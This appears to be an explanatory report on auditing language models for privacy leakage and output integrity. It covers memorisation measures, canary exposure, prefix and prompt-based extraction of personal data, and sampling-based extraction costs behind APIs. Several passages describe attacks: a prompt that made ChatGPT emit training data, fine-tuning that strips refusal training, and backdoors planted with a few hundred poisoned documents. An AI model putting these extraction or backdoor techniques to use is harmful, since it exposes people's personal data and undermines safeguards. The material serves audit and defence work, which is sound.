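# Auditing AI models for privacy leakage and integrity failures

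## What a privacy and integrity audit examines

A privacy and integrity audit examines an AI model for two kinds of failure. A privacy failure occurs when the model reveals personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. An integrity failure occurs when the model produces an output that misrepresents its source, the facts, or the model's own reasoning or actions. General safety testing covers harmful content, resistance to attempts to elicit it, and dangerous capabilities. A model can do well on those tests and still have both privacy and integrity failures.

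A privacy and integrity audit looks for failures that a test for harmful content can miss, as two invented examples show. In the first, a user asks a chatbot how to contact a woman who spoke at a village meeting, and the chatbot politely gives her real mobile number. In the second, a user uploads a report on a drug trial and asks for a summary. The summary is clear and well organised, but it says hospital admissions fell by 30%, although the report contains no figures on admissions. Neither output contains an insult, a threat or instructions for making a weapon.

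Something close to the first example happened to Fernando, a Spanish engineer, in 2026. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *El extraño caso del hombre* that an angry customer of an online pharmacy wrote to him demanding a refund after Google's Gemini Flash gave her his number as the pharmacy's. Fernando received at least eight such messages and calls between August and October, including one meant for a bicycle shop and one, traced to ChatGPT, meant for a restaurant. One woman sent him her name, her photograph and a question about an intimate medical treatment. The error exposed her private information as well as his, and it was also an integrity failure because the number belonged to none of these businesses.

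A model that gives out a real phone number has not necessarily memorised it. The number could come from the training data, a web page that the chatbot looked up, or a guess that happened to match a number in use. Personal data also doesn't have to be current. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), the chatbot gave out the writer's old address and old phone number.

### How a language model produces text

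A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot as software that repeatedly runs the model, picks a token and adds it to the text.

Picking each token is called sampling. When a setting called temperature is at zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Above zero, it draws at random, and less probable tokens come up more often as the temperature rises. The same prompt can therefore produce a phone number on one try and not on the next.

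Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicted a given text. It is the average, over the T tokens of the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Assuming for simplicity that each digit is one token, a model with no information about a ten-digit phone number spreads its probability evenly over the ten possible digits at each position, so each correct digit gets 0.1. The loss is then about 2.3 per digit, and random sampling would produce the whole number about once in ten billion tries. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.1 per digit, and sampling produces the whole number roughly 35% of the time. Many tests for leaked training data start from differences like these in loss or probability.

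Developers usually train a model in stages, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes as part of a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In pre-training, an algorithm processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its probabilities) to lower the loss. Most stray personal data gets in at this stage, because nobody reads through that much text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and better selected set. People write good answers for the model to imitate, and compare the model's outputs so that further training can favour the kind they prefer.

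Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It changes what the model is likely to output, but does not necessarily remove information stored in the weights during pre-training. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use further fine-tuning to remove refusal behaviour. A model's refusal to give someone's phone number is therefore weak evidence that the number cannot be recovered.

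### What the auditor can see, and what makes it an audit

An auditor with black-box access can send queries and read the replies. White-box access adds the weights, the exact probabilities, and perhaps the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call the wide range of access between these two gray-box. Query access also varies by service. Some services let the user set the temperature and return the log probabilities of tokens, while others return only text.

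Access to the model's output probabilities matters when a failure is rare. Suppose a prompt makes the model reveal a person's phone number in one reply out of a thousand. An auditor who sends the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the number. An auditor with the probabilities can run the model once on the prompt followed by that reply and calculate how likely the reply was.

An auditor with access to the training data can also check whether it contained the number. The developers of the Llama and DeepSeek models released the weights without the full training data, so Villa and colleagues are only partly right to associate white-box access with openly released models like these. An outsider can compute the model's loss on a record but cannot look the record up to see whether the model trained on it.

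In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 black-box tests on more than 120 models, using only queries. They found that privacy scores were almost unrelated to scores on other dimensions. They left the providers' content filters on because users encounter the system with its filters, and this let them compare proprietary and open models on the same terms. However, a good score may be due to the filter, which would not protect the model if someone obtained it directly.

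*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside scrutiny for the leading AI companies. It defines an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and verification is confirming that a specific claim is true. Counting how often a model outputs real phone numbers is evaluation, and a batch of such tests is not by itself an audit. Checking a developer's statement that it filtered phone numbers out of the training data is verification, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that through a chat interface.

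Brundage and colleagues insist that audits be done by third parties with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four assurance levels, from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to a top level where the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it, so auditors should state the conditions under which a finding holds.

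Researchers use the word "audit" more loosely, and much of what they call auditing is evaluation under the stricter definition. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy auditing" as a technical term for deliberately attacking a training procedure to measure how much privacy it actually provides.

Whatever access the auditor has, most audit tests sort cases into two groups, and two rates describe how well they do it. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 summaries contain an unsupported claim, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the bad summaries but also 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. Overall accuracy would hide this problem, because the detector is right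 about 95% of the time, and even a detector that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. The true positive rate is also of little use without the false positive rate, since a test that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%.

### Privacy as a part of confidentiality

Information security traditionally has three goals, confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), repeats NIST's definitions. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who can obtain and disclose information, "including means for protecting personal privacy and proprietary information". Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information and ensuring that it is authentic. Availability means timely and reliable access to information.

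Privacy leakage is a failure of confidentiality, which Villa and colleagues divide into the privacy of an AI system's training data and the privacy of what users give it during use. These match the two main sources of personal data leaks, the model's weights and the material in its context.

Confidentiality and privacy are not the same, though. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the theft of a model's weights as its example of a threat to confidentiality, and such a theft could be a disaster for the company without exposing anyone's personal data. Vassilev and colleagues note that the literature on attacks uses "privacy" as the heading for both kinds of loss, so a "privacy attack" may be an attempt to copy a company's model. An audit for privacy leakage, as the term is used here, covers only information about people. Some of that information may already be public, and the theory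 of contextual integrity (a theory of privacy, despite its name) applies to such cases.

### Three meanings of "integrity"

The definition of integrity that OpenSSF repeats is about modification, and the usual sense in AI security follows from it. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. They explicitly exclude ordinary inaccuracy that no attacker caused. Banerjee and Aarne likewise define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. The invented summary of the drug trial is not an integrity failure under either definition, because nobody tampered with anything.

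In a second, broader sense, integrity concerns the reliability of a system's outputs. This sense is older than language models. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* collects some two dozen definitions from government documents. Most concern unauthorised changes, but one, from a Defense Department standard, describes a state in which computerised data "is the same as that in the source documents" and has not been accidentally or maliciously altered. Another, from satellite navigation and similar services, defines integrity as a measure of how far users can trust the information supplied to be correct, including timely warnings when they should not use it. That definition would need very little editing to apply to a chatbot.

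The security researcher Bruce Schneier has argued for the broad sense of integrity, in which a failure doesn't require an attacker. In Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity*, he compares a system that cannot guarantee the accuracy of its data to a website that leaves personal data exposed. He argues that the system has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody tampered with the data, just as the website has suffered a privacy breach even if nobody looked at it. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), Schneier later cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which knocked out Windows machines around the world, as an integrity failure with no malicious actor.

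"Integrity" can also refer to the health of public information as a whole. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "ecosystem integrity" to mean that the information people and AI systems rely on stays diverse, open to inspection and free of degradation by synthetic text. They distinguish this from "epistemic integrity", which means that a system represents evidence and uncertainty faithfully enough for users to judge how far to rely on it. OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* describes a hypothetical security analyst who receives an AI-generated briefing drawn from manipulated reports. The model works as designed, but the briefing is wrong. An output audit could rate the briefing as perfectly faithful, because it agrees with its sources, but not factual, because it doesn't agree with the world. Fixing the supply of reports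 is not the responsibility of the model's auditor.

The rest of this report uses "integrity failure" in the second sense, to mean an output that misrepresents its source, the facts, or the model's own reasoning or actions, whether or not an attacker is involved.

Tampering needs different tests because an attacker can hide it from any test of ordinary performance. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors, behaviours that attackers train into a model and that stay dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a random string, or a combination of conditions that would never occur together in the developer's own tests. An auditor could check 100,000 ordinary summaries, find almost no errors, and still have no evidence about what the model does when the trigger appears. A model's size does not protect it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were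 enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Their remedies include tracing where training data came from, securing the computers used for training, probing the model for suspicious behaviour and searching the weights for malicious patterns. These measures would not catch the false figure in the drug-trial summary, because a model can make up a number even if nobody has tampered with it.

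Researchers disagree on how to classify hallucination, the usual word for fluent output that is false or unsupported. Villa and colleagues count protection against incorrect and unreliable responses as part of integrity, alongside protection against tampering. Deniz and colleagues class hallucination as a safety failure because it arises during intended use and not under attack, but elsewhere in the same paper they call it an integrity failure. The label matters little until someone averages test results into a single score. aiXamine groups tests of hallucination with tests of harmful content and unnecessary refusals under "Safety & Reliability", so anyone reading a single safety score from such a suite has to check which tests it includes.

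## What it means for a model to have memorised personal data

A model has memorised a training record if it treats the record differently from how it would have without training on it. Extraction means getting a model to output a piece of its training data. Whether extraction succeeds depends on what the model has memorised, but also on who is asking, how they ask, and how many times they try. A model may therefore have memorised a phone number that nobody has yet extracted. Researchers have several measures of memorisation and extraction, which require different kinds of access and can rank two models' risk differently.

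### Counterfactual memorisation

The measure closest to the definition compares models that trained on a record with models that did not. For a record x:

memorisation(x) = average loss on x of models trained without x − average loss on x of models trained with x

A score near zero means the record made little difference. In the earlier phone number example, training cut the loss from 2.3 to 0.1 per digit, so the score would be 2.2.

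Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, measured memorisation of medical texts in English, Spanish, French and Italian, training ten classifiers per language. Most texts scored close to zero in all four languages, but 5–8% of the English and Italian texts showed measurable memorisation, and a few French texts scored far above the rest. An average over all records would obscure these cases, each of which would be a person's medical history in a real set of patient files.

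A low counterfactual score doesn't guarantee a low extraction rate. Spanish had the lowest counterfactual score, but when Mishra and colleagues gave text-generating models five words of a training text, the Spanish model reproduced over 6,000 distinct passages and the English one fewer than 1,000. The two tests used different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be wary of relying on one measure.

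Counterfactual memorisation is also hard to measure, because few auditors can train a large language model even once, let alone several times with and without a given record. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) uses an easier substitute, comparing the model with a separate one that has not seen the text. The weakness of this method is that a better model will predict most texts better, including those it has not memorised.

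### Canary exposure

Exposure needs only one trained model, but someone has to plant a record in the training data first. Such an artificial record is a canary. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wrote a sentence with blanks, filled the blanks with random digits and added the result to the training data. After training, they ranked all the ways of filling the blanks by the probability that the model gave to each, and calculated

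exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the planted value)

Nine blank digits allow a billion values. The planted number's exposure is about 30 if it ranks first, about 20 if it ranks 1,000th, and 1 if it ranks in the middle of the list, as it would by chance. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

In one of their experiments, on a small network trained on financial news, the planted number ranked first out of a billion. The runner-up differed from it by a single digit and was about 15 times less probable. But picking the most probable digit each time would not have produced the planted number, because the most probable first digit was 0 and the number began with 2. Exposure can pick up memorisation that a test of outputs misses. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, uses it to catch slight rises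 in probability when the generated text shows no sign of memorisation.

Exposure scores are only comparable if the canaries have the same number of possible values. With 1,000 possible values, an exposure of 10 means the planted value ranks first, but with a billion, it means nearly a million other values rank above the planted one.

An auditor can estimate exposure from a random sample of alternatives instead of computing a billion probabilities. The estimate is the negative logarithm (base 2) of the share of sampled alternatives that are at least as probable under the model as the planted value. A sample of 1,000 cannot measure an exposure much above 10, so Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolated from it.

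They also tested Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared once among a billion word sequences had negligible exposure. A canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which made it about 1,000 times more probable than a random phrase of the same form, but still far too improbable for a user to see.

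### Extraction with and without the prefix

Discoverable extraction starts from a record that the auditor knows was in the training data. The auditor cuts the record in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with exactly the second part (the suffix). Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the formal version, which amounts to this:

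a record is discoverably extractable if model(prefix) = suffix

Here model(prefix) is usually the greedy output, produced by taking the most probable token at every step. The prefix and suffix are commonly 50 tokens each. The test takes little compute, and developers often report its result when they release a model.

An outsider may not have the prefix. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, therefore define a second kind of extraction. A training text x is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt p such that

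model(p) = x

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) defines a text as k-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training documents. The paper allows only short prompts, because a chatbot will repeat almost any sentence on request, and every sentence in the training data would otherwise count as memorised. The number of documents matters because extracting a private phone number that appears on one page is more worrying than extracting a city's postcode that appears on thousands.

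For some years, the two kinds of extraction gave very different results. Models typically completed about 1% of their training data when given the prefixes, whereas the attack on GPT-2 without prefixes had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of its training data. Nasr and colleagues found that most of this gap arose because researchers were checking the output by hand. The attacks were already extracting large amounts of training text, but researchers could confirm only a tiny part of it.

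### Extraction as a probability

A greedy test makes one attempt per record and gets a yes or a no. Real users usually get randomly sampled replies and can ask again. Hayes and colleagues therefore ask whether the suffix appears at least once in n samples with probability at least p. If q is the probability that one sample contains the suffix, the probability that all n samples miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the condition is

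1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a model outputs a certain phone number in 1% of samples. The probability that the number appears at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An auditor needs about 230 samples for a 90% chance of seeing it. Greedy decoding may never produce the number, because if even one of its digits is only the second most likely at that point, greedy decoding picks a different digit on every attempt.

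Hayes and colleagues found a case like this in Pythia 12B, an open model. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were each the model's top choice, but the 37th was its second choice, so the greedy output diverged from the suffix at that point. With random sampling, the model produced the whole 50-token suffix 16% of the time.

An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can calculate q from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens, and then use the formula to get n. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that this shortcut works by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in tokens over a series of steps instead of from left to right.

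The greedy test can miss much of what repeated sampling extracts. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a large public collection of company correspondence, the greedy test extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.1% from Pythia 12B. With enough samples, the figures rose to 9% and 16%. The greedy test also wrongly rated Pythia 1B as leakier than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another open model. With repeated sampling, GPT-Neo was leakier at every number of samples.

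Greedy extraction rates can also overstate how much a model leaks to an ordinary user. Counting only passages with at least an even chance of appearing, an auditor would need more than 17 samples from Pythia 2.8B to reach its greedy rate. A service that limits users to a few attempts might therefore leak less than its greedy rate suggests. An extraction rate means little without the number of attempts, the sampling settings and the threshold p.

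Long exact matches are good evidence of memorisation, even at very large n. Hayes and colleagues tested whether enough samples would also produce text that the model had not trained on, by running the same calculation on 10,000 unseen emails. Requiring a 90% chance of success, they found that 500,000 samples would produce 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

### How an extraction test works

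The choice of targets can largely determine the result of an extraction test. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested GPT-Neo 1.3B on 1,000 passages from a public extraction challenge and recovered about half of them. Hayes and colleagues got less than 0.8% from the same model with their greedy test on the Enron emails. Al Sahili and colleagues drew 20 samples per prefix, which accounts for some of the difference. Most of it must come from the passages, since the challenge's organisers had picked ones that were fairly easy to extract. A privacy audit should target personal data, because a rate for random web text is weak evidence about phone numbers. Hayes and colleagues also recommend measuring sensitive targets separately.

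The auditor then chooses a prompt. If the auditor has the training record, the text that precedes the target is hard to improve on. Liu and colleagues found that prompts optimised by an algorithm did barely better than a plain 50-token prefix, despite using hundreds of times more queries. An auditor without the record has to try many different prompts. Nasr and colleagues started from hundreds of millions of five-token snippets of Wikipedia. In either case, the prompt must not contain a cue that reveals the answer, such as the surname that makes up most of an email address.

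The auditor then samples outputs from the model. In *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the extraction of personal data, repeated and varied queries raised the extraction rate by up to five times over a single query. Al Sahili and colleagues saw the gains taper off after about 20 samples per prefix. Some sampling settings make a target impossible to extract. If the software samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it will never generate a suffix that needs a lower-ranked token. For this step, auditors can use Meta's *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), software that takes prompts, targets and sampling settings and returns the generated text, token scores and extraction rates.

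Auditors need a rule for deciding when an output matches the target. Nasr and colleagues counted an output as training data if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training set. They had looked for overlaps with news articles written after the training data was collected, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. This rule would miss a phone number on its own, which is only a few tokens long. Al Sahili and colleagues instead require the exact digits. But a short target is more likely to be matched by chance. A random guess at a four-digit extension has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

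Finally, the auditor confirms the result against the training data. This step matters most when the test produces candidates without a known answer. Al Sahili and colleagues took the highest-ranked completion for each prefix, and nearly half of these were wrong even with their best method. An auditor who has the training data can check a candidate by searching for it. Nasr and colleagues made this search fast enough for billions of tokens by building a sorted index of the whole training set.

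### When the training data is secret

An outside auditor without the training data cannot run that search. The team that attacked GPT-2 manually searched the web for the model's outputs, then had OpenAI check them against the training data. Nasr and colleagues merged several public web datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and searched that instead.

A public collection is only a substitute for the training data, and the resulting count is a minimum because the collection may lack some of the text the model trained on. A match shows that the text was public, and the auditor has to infer that the model trained on it. This inference is safe enough for 50 identical tokens but much weaker for a phone number, particularly if the chatbot can search the web, so the auditor should turn web search off before the test.

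Public data doesn't help with records that were never public, such as the customer emails a company uses for fine-tuning. The auditor can ask the developer to search the training data, or arrange to plant canaries before training. The auditor can also use a membership score, which estimates from the model's behaviour whether a text was in the training data, but these scores miss many of the texts that were. When Al Sahili and colleagues set the threshold to let through 5% of wrong completions, their best score let through only 41–47% of the correct ones.

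### Early results, and what refusal training hides

A language model can memorise individual records even if its average loss is only slightly lower on its training data than on new text, because a few memorised records barely affect the average. When Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, its loss was only about 10% lower on its training data, and many researchers took such small gaps as evidence that large language models memorised very little. Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 suspicious samples and found that more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training data. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

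In further work in 2022, Carlini and others found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text is repeated in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Al Sahili and colleagues, who summarise these findings, later also found that larger models memorise more. They recovered 20% of passages that each appeared only once in the training data from a model with 125 million parameters, and 71% from one with 6 billion.

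Nasr and colleagues then measured how much training text models produce without the prefix. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models, and each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training data. The count kept growing as they generated more, and after 500 times as much text, GPT-Neo 6B had produced over 30 million such strings. A short test can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more of these strings than GPT-Neo 6B, but it began to run out of new ones sooner.

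The same team also tested ChatGPT, which then ran on the model gpt-3.5-turbo. With the usual prompts, it seemed 50 times more private than any earlier model. The team then found a type of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce text resembling raw web pages. Under this attack, it output training data 150 times as often as before. The team recovered more than 10,000 training examples with $200 of queries.

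The memorised text had therefore been in the model all along, and the training that made it a well-behaved chatbot had only made the text less likely to appear. The attack is now obsolete. It worked on no other production model that the team tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with it before they published. But a different attack, which included further fine-tuning, also got training text out of a refusal-trained version of Llama 3, in as many as 19% of responses (*Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025).

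### How often a value must appear before it comes out

Pre-training data is too large and messy for anyone to control how often a phone number appears in it. Fine-tuning data is easier to control, and it is also where a company is most likely to use its own customers' records. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) used fine-tuning to find out how many times a value must be repeated before it can be extracted.

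The researchers planted 800 different email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary examples. Each value appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times; 200 values appeared once and 80 appeared 50 times. They fine-tuned four small models of roughly one to two billion parameters each, and repeated every run with three random seeds. One of the models, VaultGemma, had been pre-trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result. To test a model, the researchers gave it the text that had preceded a value in training and counted a success if the value appeared anywhere in the greedy output.

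They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two alternatives. Gradient clipping caps how far a single example can push the model's weights. Private training uses clipping and also adds random noise to achieve differential privacy, here with an epsilon of 5. The table gives the share of planted values they recovered under ordinary training and under clipping alone.

| Model | Training | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
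|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | ordinary | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | clipping | 0% | 2% | 39% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ordinary | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | clipping | 5% | 41% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | ordinary | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | clipping | 0% | 0% | 6% | 83% |
| VaultGemma 1B | ordinary | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% |
| VaultGemma 1B | clipping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

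With ordinary training, Llama and Gemma 2 reproduced at least half of the values at 10 repetitions, while Gemma 3 did so only at 50. VaultGemma never reached half. The models almost never reproduced values that appeared once, which also suggests that they could not simply infer the values from the prompt.

The groups contained different values, so some might have been easier to memorise. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 values at each level of repetition. Recovery rose from 0% at one repetition to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty. This is convincing evidence that repetition itself caused the increase.

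Clipping reduced leakage in some models but not others. It raised the number of repetitions needed to recover half of the values from 10 to 50 for Llama and from 10 to 20 for Gemma 2. It made almost no difference to VaultGemma at 50 repetitions, and Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping than without. A company that relied on clipping alone would have to test its own model to know whether clipping had reduced leakage.

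The researchers recovered nothing from the privately trained models in 9,600 extraction attempts across all models, seeds and repetition levels. Drawing ten random samples per value instead of one greedy output did not change this. The evidence is weaker than the total suggests, because most attempts concerned values that appeared only a few times. At 50 repetitions, the researchers made 240 attempts per model. Even if these were fully independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true extraction rate of about 1%.

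Private training also lowered accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about 33%. Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping to 47% with private training, and VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%. Gemma 2 is better evidence than these two that private training can prevent leakage without preventing learning, since it kept an accuracy of 74% and still leaked nothing.

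The repetition thresholds would make a poor rule of thumb. Each model trained on the data three times, so a value with 10 repetitions came up 30 times in training. The training settings matter even more. In a separate set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose the settings that gave each model the best performance on its tasks. VaultGemma, which had leaked nothing at 10 repetitions, now leaked 96% of the values at that level. Gemma 3 went from 1% to 94%, and leaked 30% of the values that appeared only once in the data. VaultGemma's private pre-training protects its pre-training data but evidently does little for data added later.

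Al Sahili and colleagues also found heavy leakage after a single appearance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which Noor and colleagues also used, on emails containing phone numbers, and recovered 34% of the numbers that appeared once. They recovered 45% from another small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The training settings or the choice of data could explain why these rates are higher than the near-zero rates in the table. The Enron emails they used have been in public datasets for years, so the models might have seen some of the numbers before fine-tuning, and the text of an email can contain cues to the number. Either way, removing duplicates from the fine-tuning data does not make the data safe.

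Noor and colleagues also tested whether exposure predicts which values will be extracted, and found that it does, but not well. In a random pair of one extracted value and one that was not extracted, the extracted value has the higher exposure about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A membership score did worse, at 54%. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular person's number can be extracted still has to try extracting it.

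### Models behind an API

Most people who build on a leading model reach it through an application programming interface (API), a channel that takes a prompt and returns text. When Liu and colleagues compared providers, OpenAI's GPT-5 returned no token probabilities and gave users no control over sampling. Anthropic's Claude allowed some control over sampling but returned no probabilities. Google's Gemini allowed control over sampling and returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. Hiding the probabilities hinders attackers, but it also hinders outside auditors, who then have to rely on counting outputs.

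Liu and colleagues propose to measure the risk by what extraction costs. A model behind an API is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ tries on average to get any protected sequence of l tokens out of it. If q is the highest probability that a single try produces any one of these sequences, then

b = −log₂ q

For the phone number that appears in 1% of samples, b is about 6.6, which corresponds to 100 tries. If greedy decoding produces a protected sequence, b is zero. The score for the whole dataset is that of its most exposed record. This suits personal data better than a percentage, which could hide one poorly protected person among a thousand well-protected ones.

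q depends on the sampling settings, which an attacker may be able to change, so Liu and colleagues assume the worst case for each token. If the correct next token is the model's third choice, an attacker can restrict sampling to the top three tokens and raise the temperature until they are equally likely. The correct token then comes up a third of the time, which is the most these two controls allow. In general, a token with rank r has probability at most 1/r, and multiplying these limits over the sequence gives an upper bound on q. In the Pythia example, one token had rank 2 and all the others had rank 1, so the bound is 50%, compared with the 16% that Hayes and colleagues measured at one fixed setting.

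This bound is deliberately cautious. It assumes that the attacker knows the rank of every correct token in advance, so no real attacker could reach it reliably. A test at fixed settings, by contrast, underestimates leakage. On Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues found that sampling from a fixed number of top tokens extracted at most about 1.5% of sequences, even with 100,000 tries, because many of the others contained a token that the setting excluded. They used open models as stand-ins for commercial APIs, so the results show how the measure behaves but not how much any commercial service leaks.

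An attacker with about four billion tries (b = 32) could extract 20% of a set of passages about books from the original Llama model. As a defence, training the model as a chatbot and then specifically against copying text reduced this to 0.4%. That greatly reduces what can be extracted through the API, though the text may still be in the weights.

Liu and colleagues also argue that neither a low membership score nor differential privacy sets an upper limit on extraction. Both concern how much one record changes the model's behaviour, whereas extraction depends on how likely the model is to output the text, whatever the reason. A model trained with differential privacy could still output an office phone number that appears on thousands of web pages, because removing any one page would make almost no difference. Liu and colleagues even found passages that were easy to extract from models that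 had not trained on them.

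## Telling recall from a good guess

An auditor gives a model the text "Jane Doe, Acme Ltd" and the model outputs jane.doe@acme.com. Suppose that this is Jane's real address and that it appears on a web page in the training data. It is tempting to conclude that the model memorised it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Given Jane's name and employer, the model output the address.
2. The address is correct.
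3. The address was in the training data.
4. A model that had not trained on the address would not have output it.
5. Therefore, the model memorised the address.

An auditor with the training data can check the first three premises, but the fourth is probably false. Many companies build email addresses from a first name, a surname and the company's name. A model that has trained on thousands of these can guess Jane's address without having trained on it. The argument would be much stronger for a random ten-digit phone number, which a model has almost no chance of guessing.

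Testing the fourth premise requires a guessing baseline, the rate at which the model gets the right answer for people whose records it has not trained on. Suppose a model correctly produces 30 of 1,000 addresses in its training data and 28 of 1,000 similar addresses that were not in it. Memorisation then accounts for about two of the 30 correct addresses, and a difference that small could easily be chance. An auditor without the baseline could mistake all 30 for leaks.

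### Cue-resistant memorisation

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that a correct output is evidence of memorisation only if the prompt did not already give most of the answer away. They call their approach cue-resistant memorisation. It starts by measuring how much of the target is in the prompt:

overlap = (length of the longest run of characters that is in both the target and the prompt) / (length of the target)

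Capitals, spaces and punctuation don't count. For an email address, they drop the ending (such as ".com"), calculate the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @, and average the two, weighted by length. With the prompt "Jane Doe, Acme Ltd", jane.doe@acme.com has an overlap of 1. If Jane's address were bluefish@acme.com, the overlap would be 0.42, because the prompt contains the domain but matches only one letter of "bluefish" at a time. A model that produced this address would be much more likely to have memorised it.

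The auditor then picks a threshold τ and ignores every target with an overlap at or above it:

hit rate(τ) = share of targets that the model reproduces exactly, among targets with overlap below τ

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, all trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages. They picked out names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number, and checked whether the greedy output contained it. The table shows the results before they applied any threshold.

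| Model | Target | Hit rate | Average overlap of hits | Average overlap of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3, 13 billion parameters | email | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 13 billion parameters | phone | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion parameters | email | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion parameters | phone | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2, 560 million parameters | email | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
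| mGPT2, 560 million parameters | phone | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the hit rates fell to nearly zero in every language. Luo and colleagues read through the phone hits and found that many of the prompts already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Half of the largest model's 118 phone hits were in French, where these near-duplicates were common.

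They also ran the test on 16,826 records from outside the training data. At every threshold, the hit rate was almost the same as for the training records. This comparison is better evidence than the overlap scores because it includes a guessing baseline, which tests the fourth premise directly.

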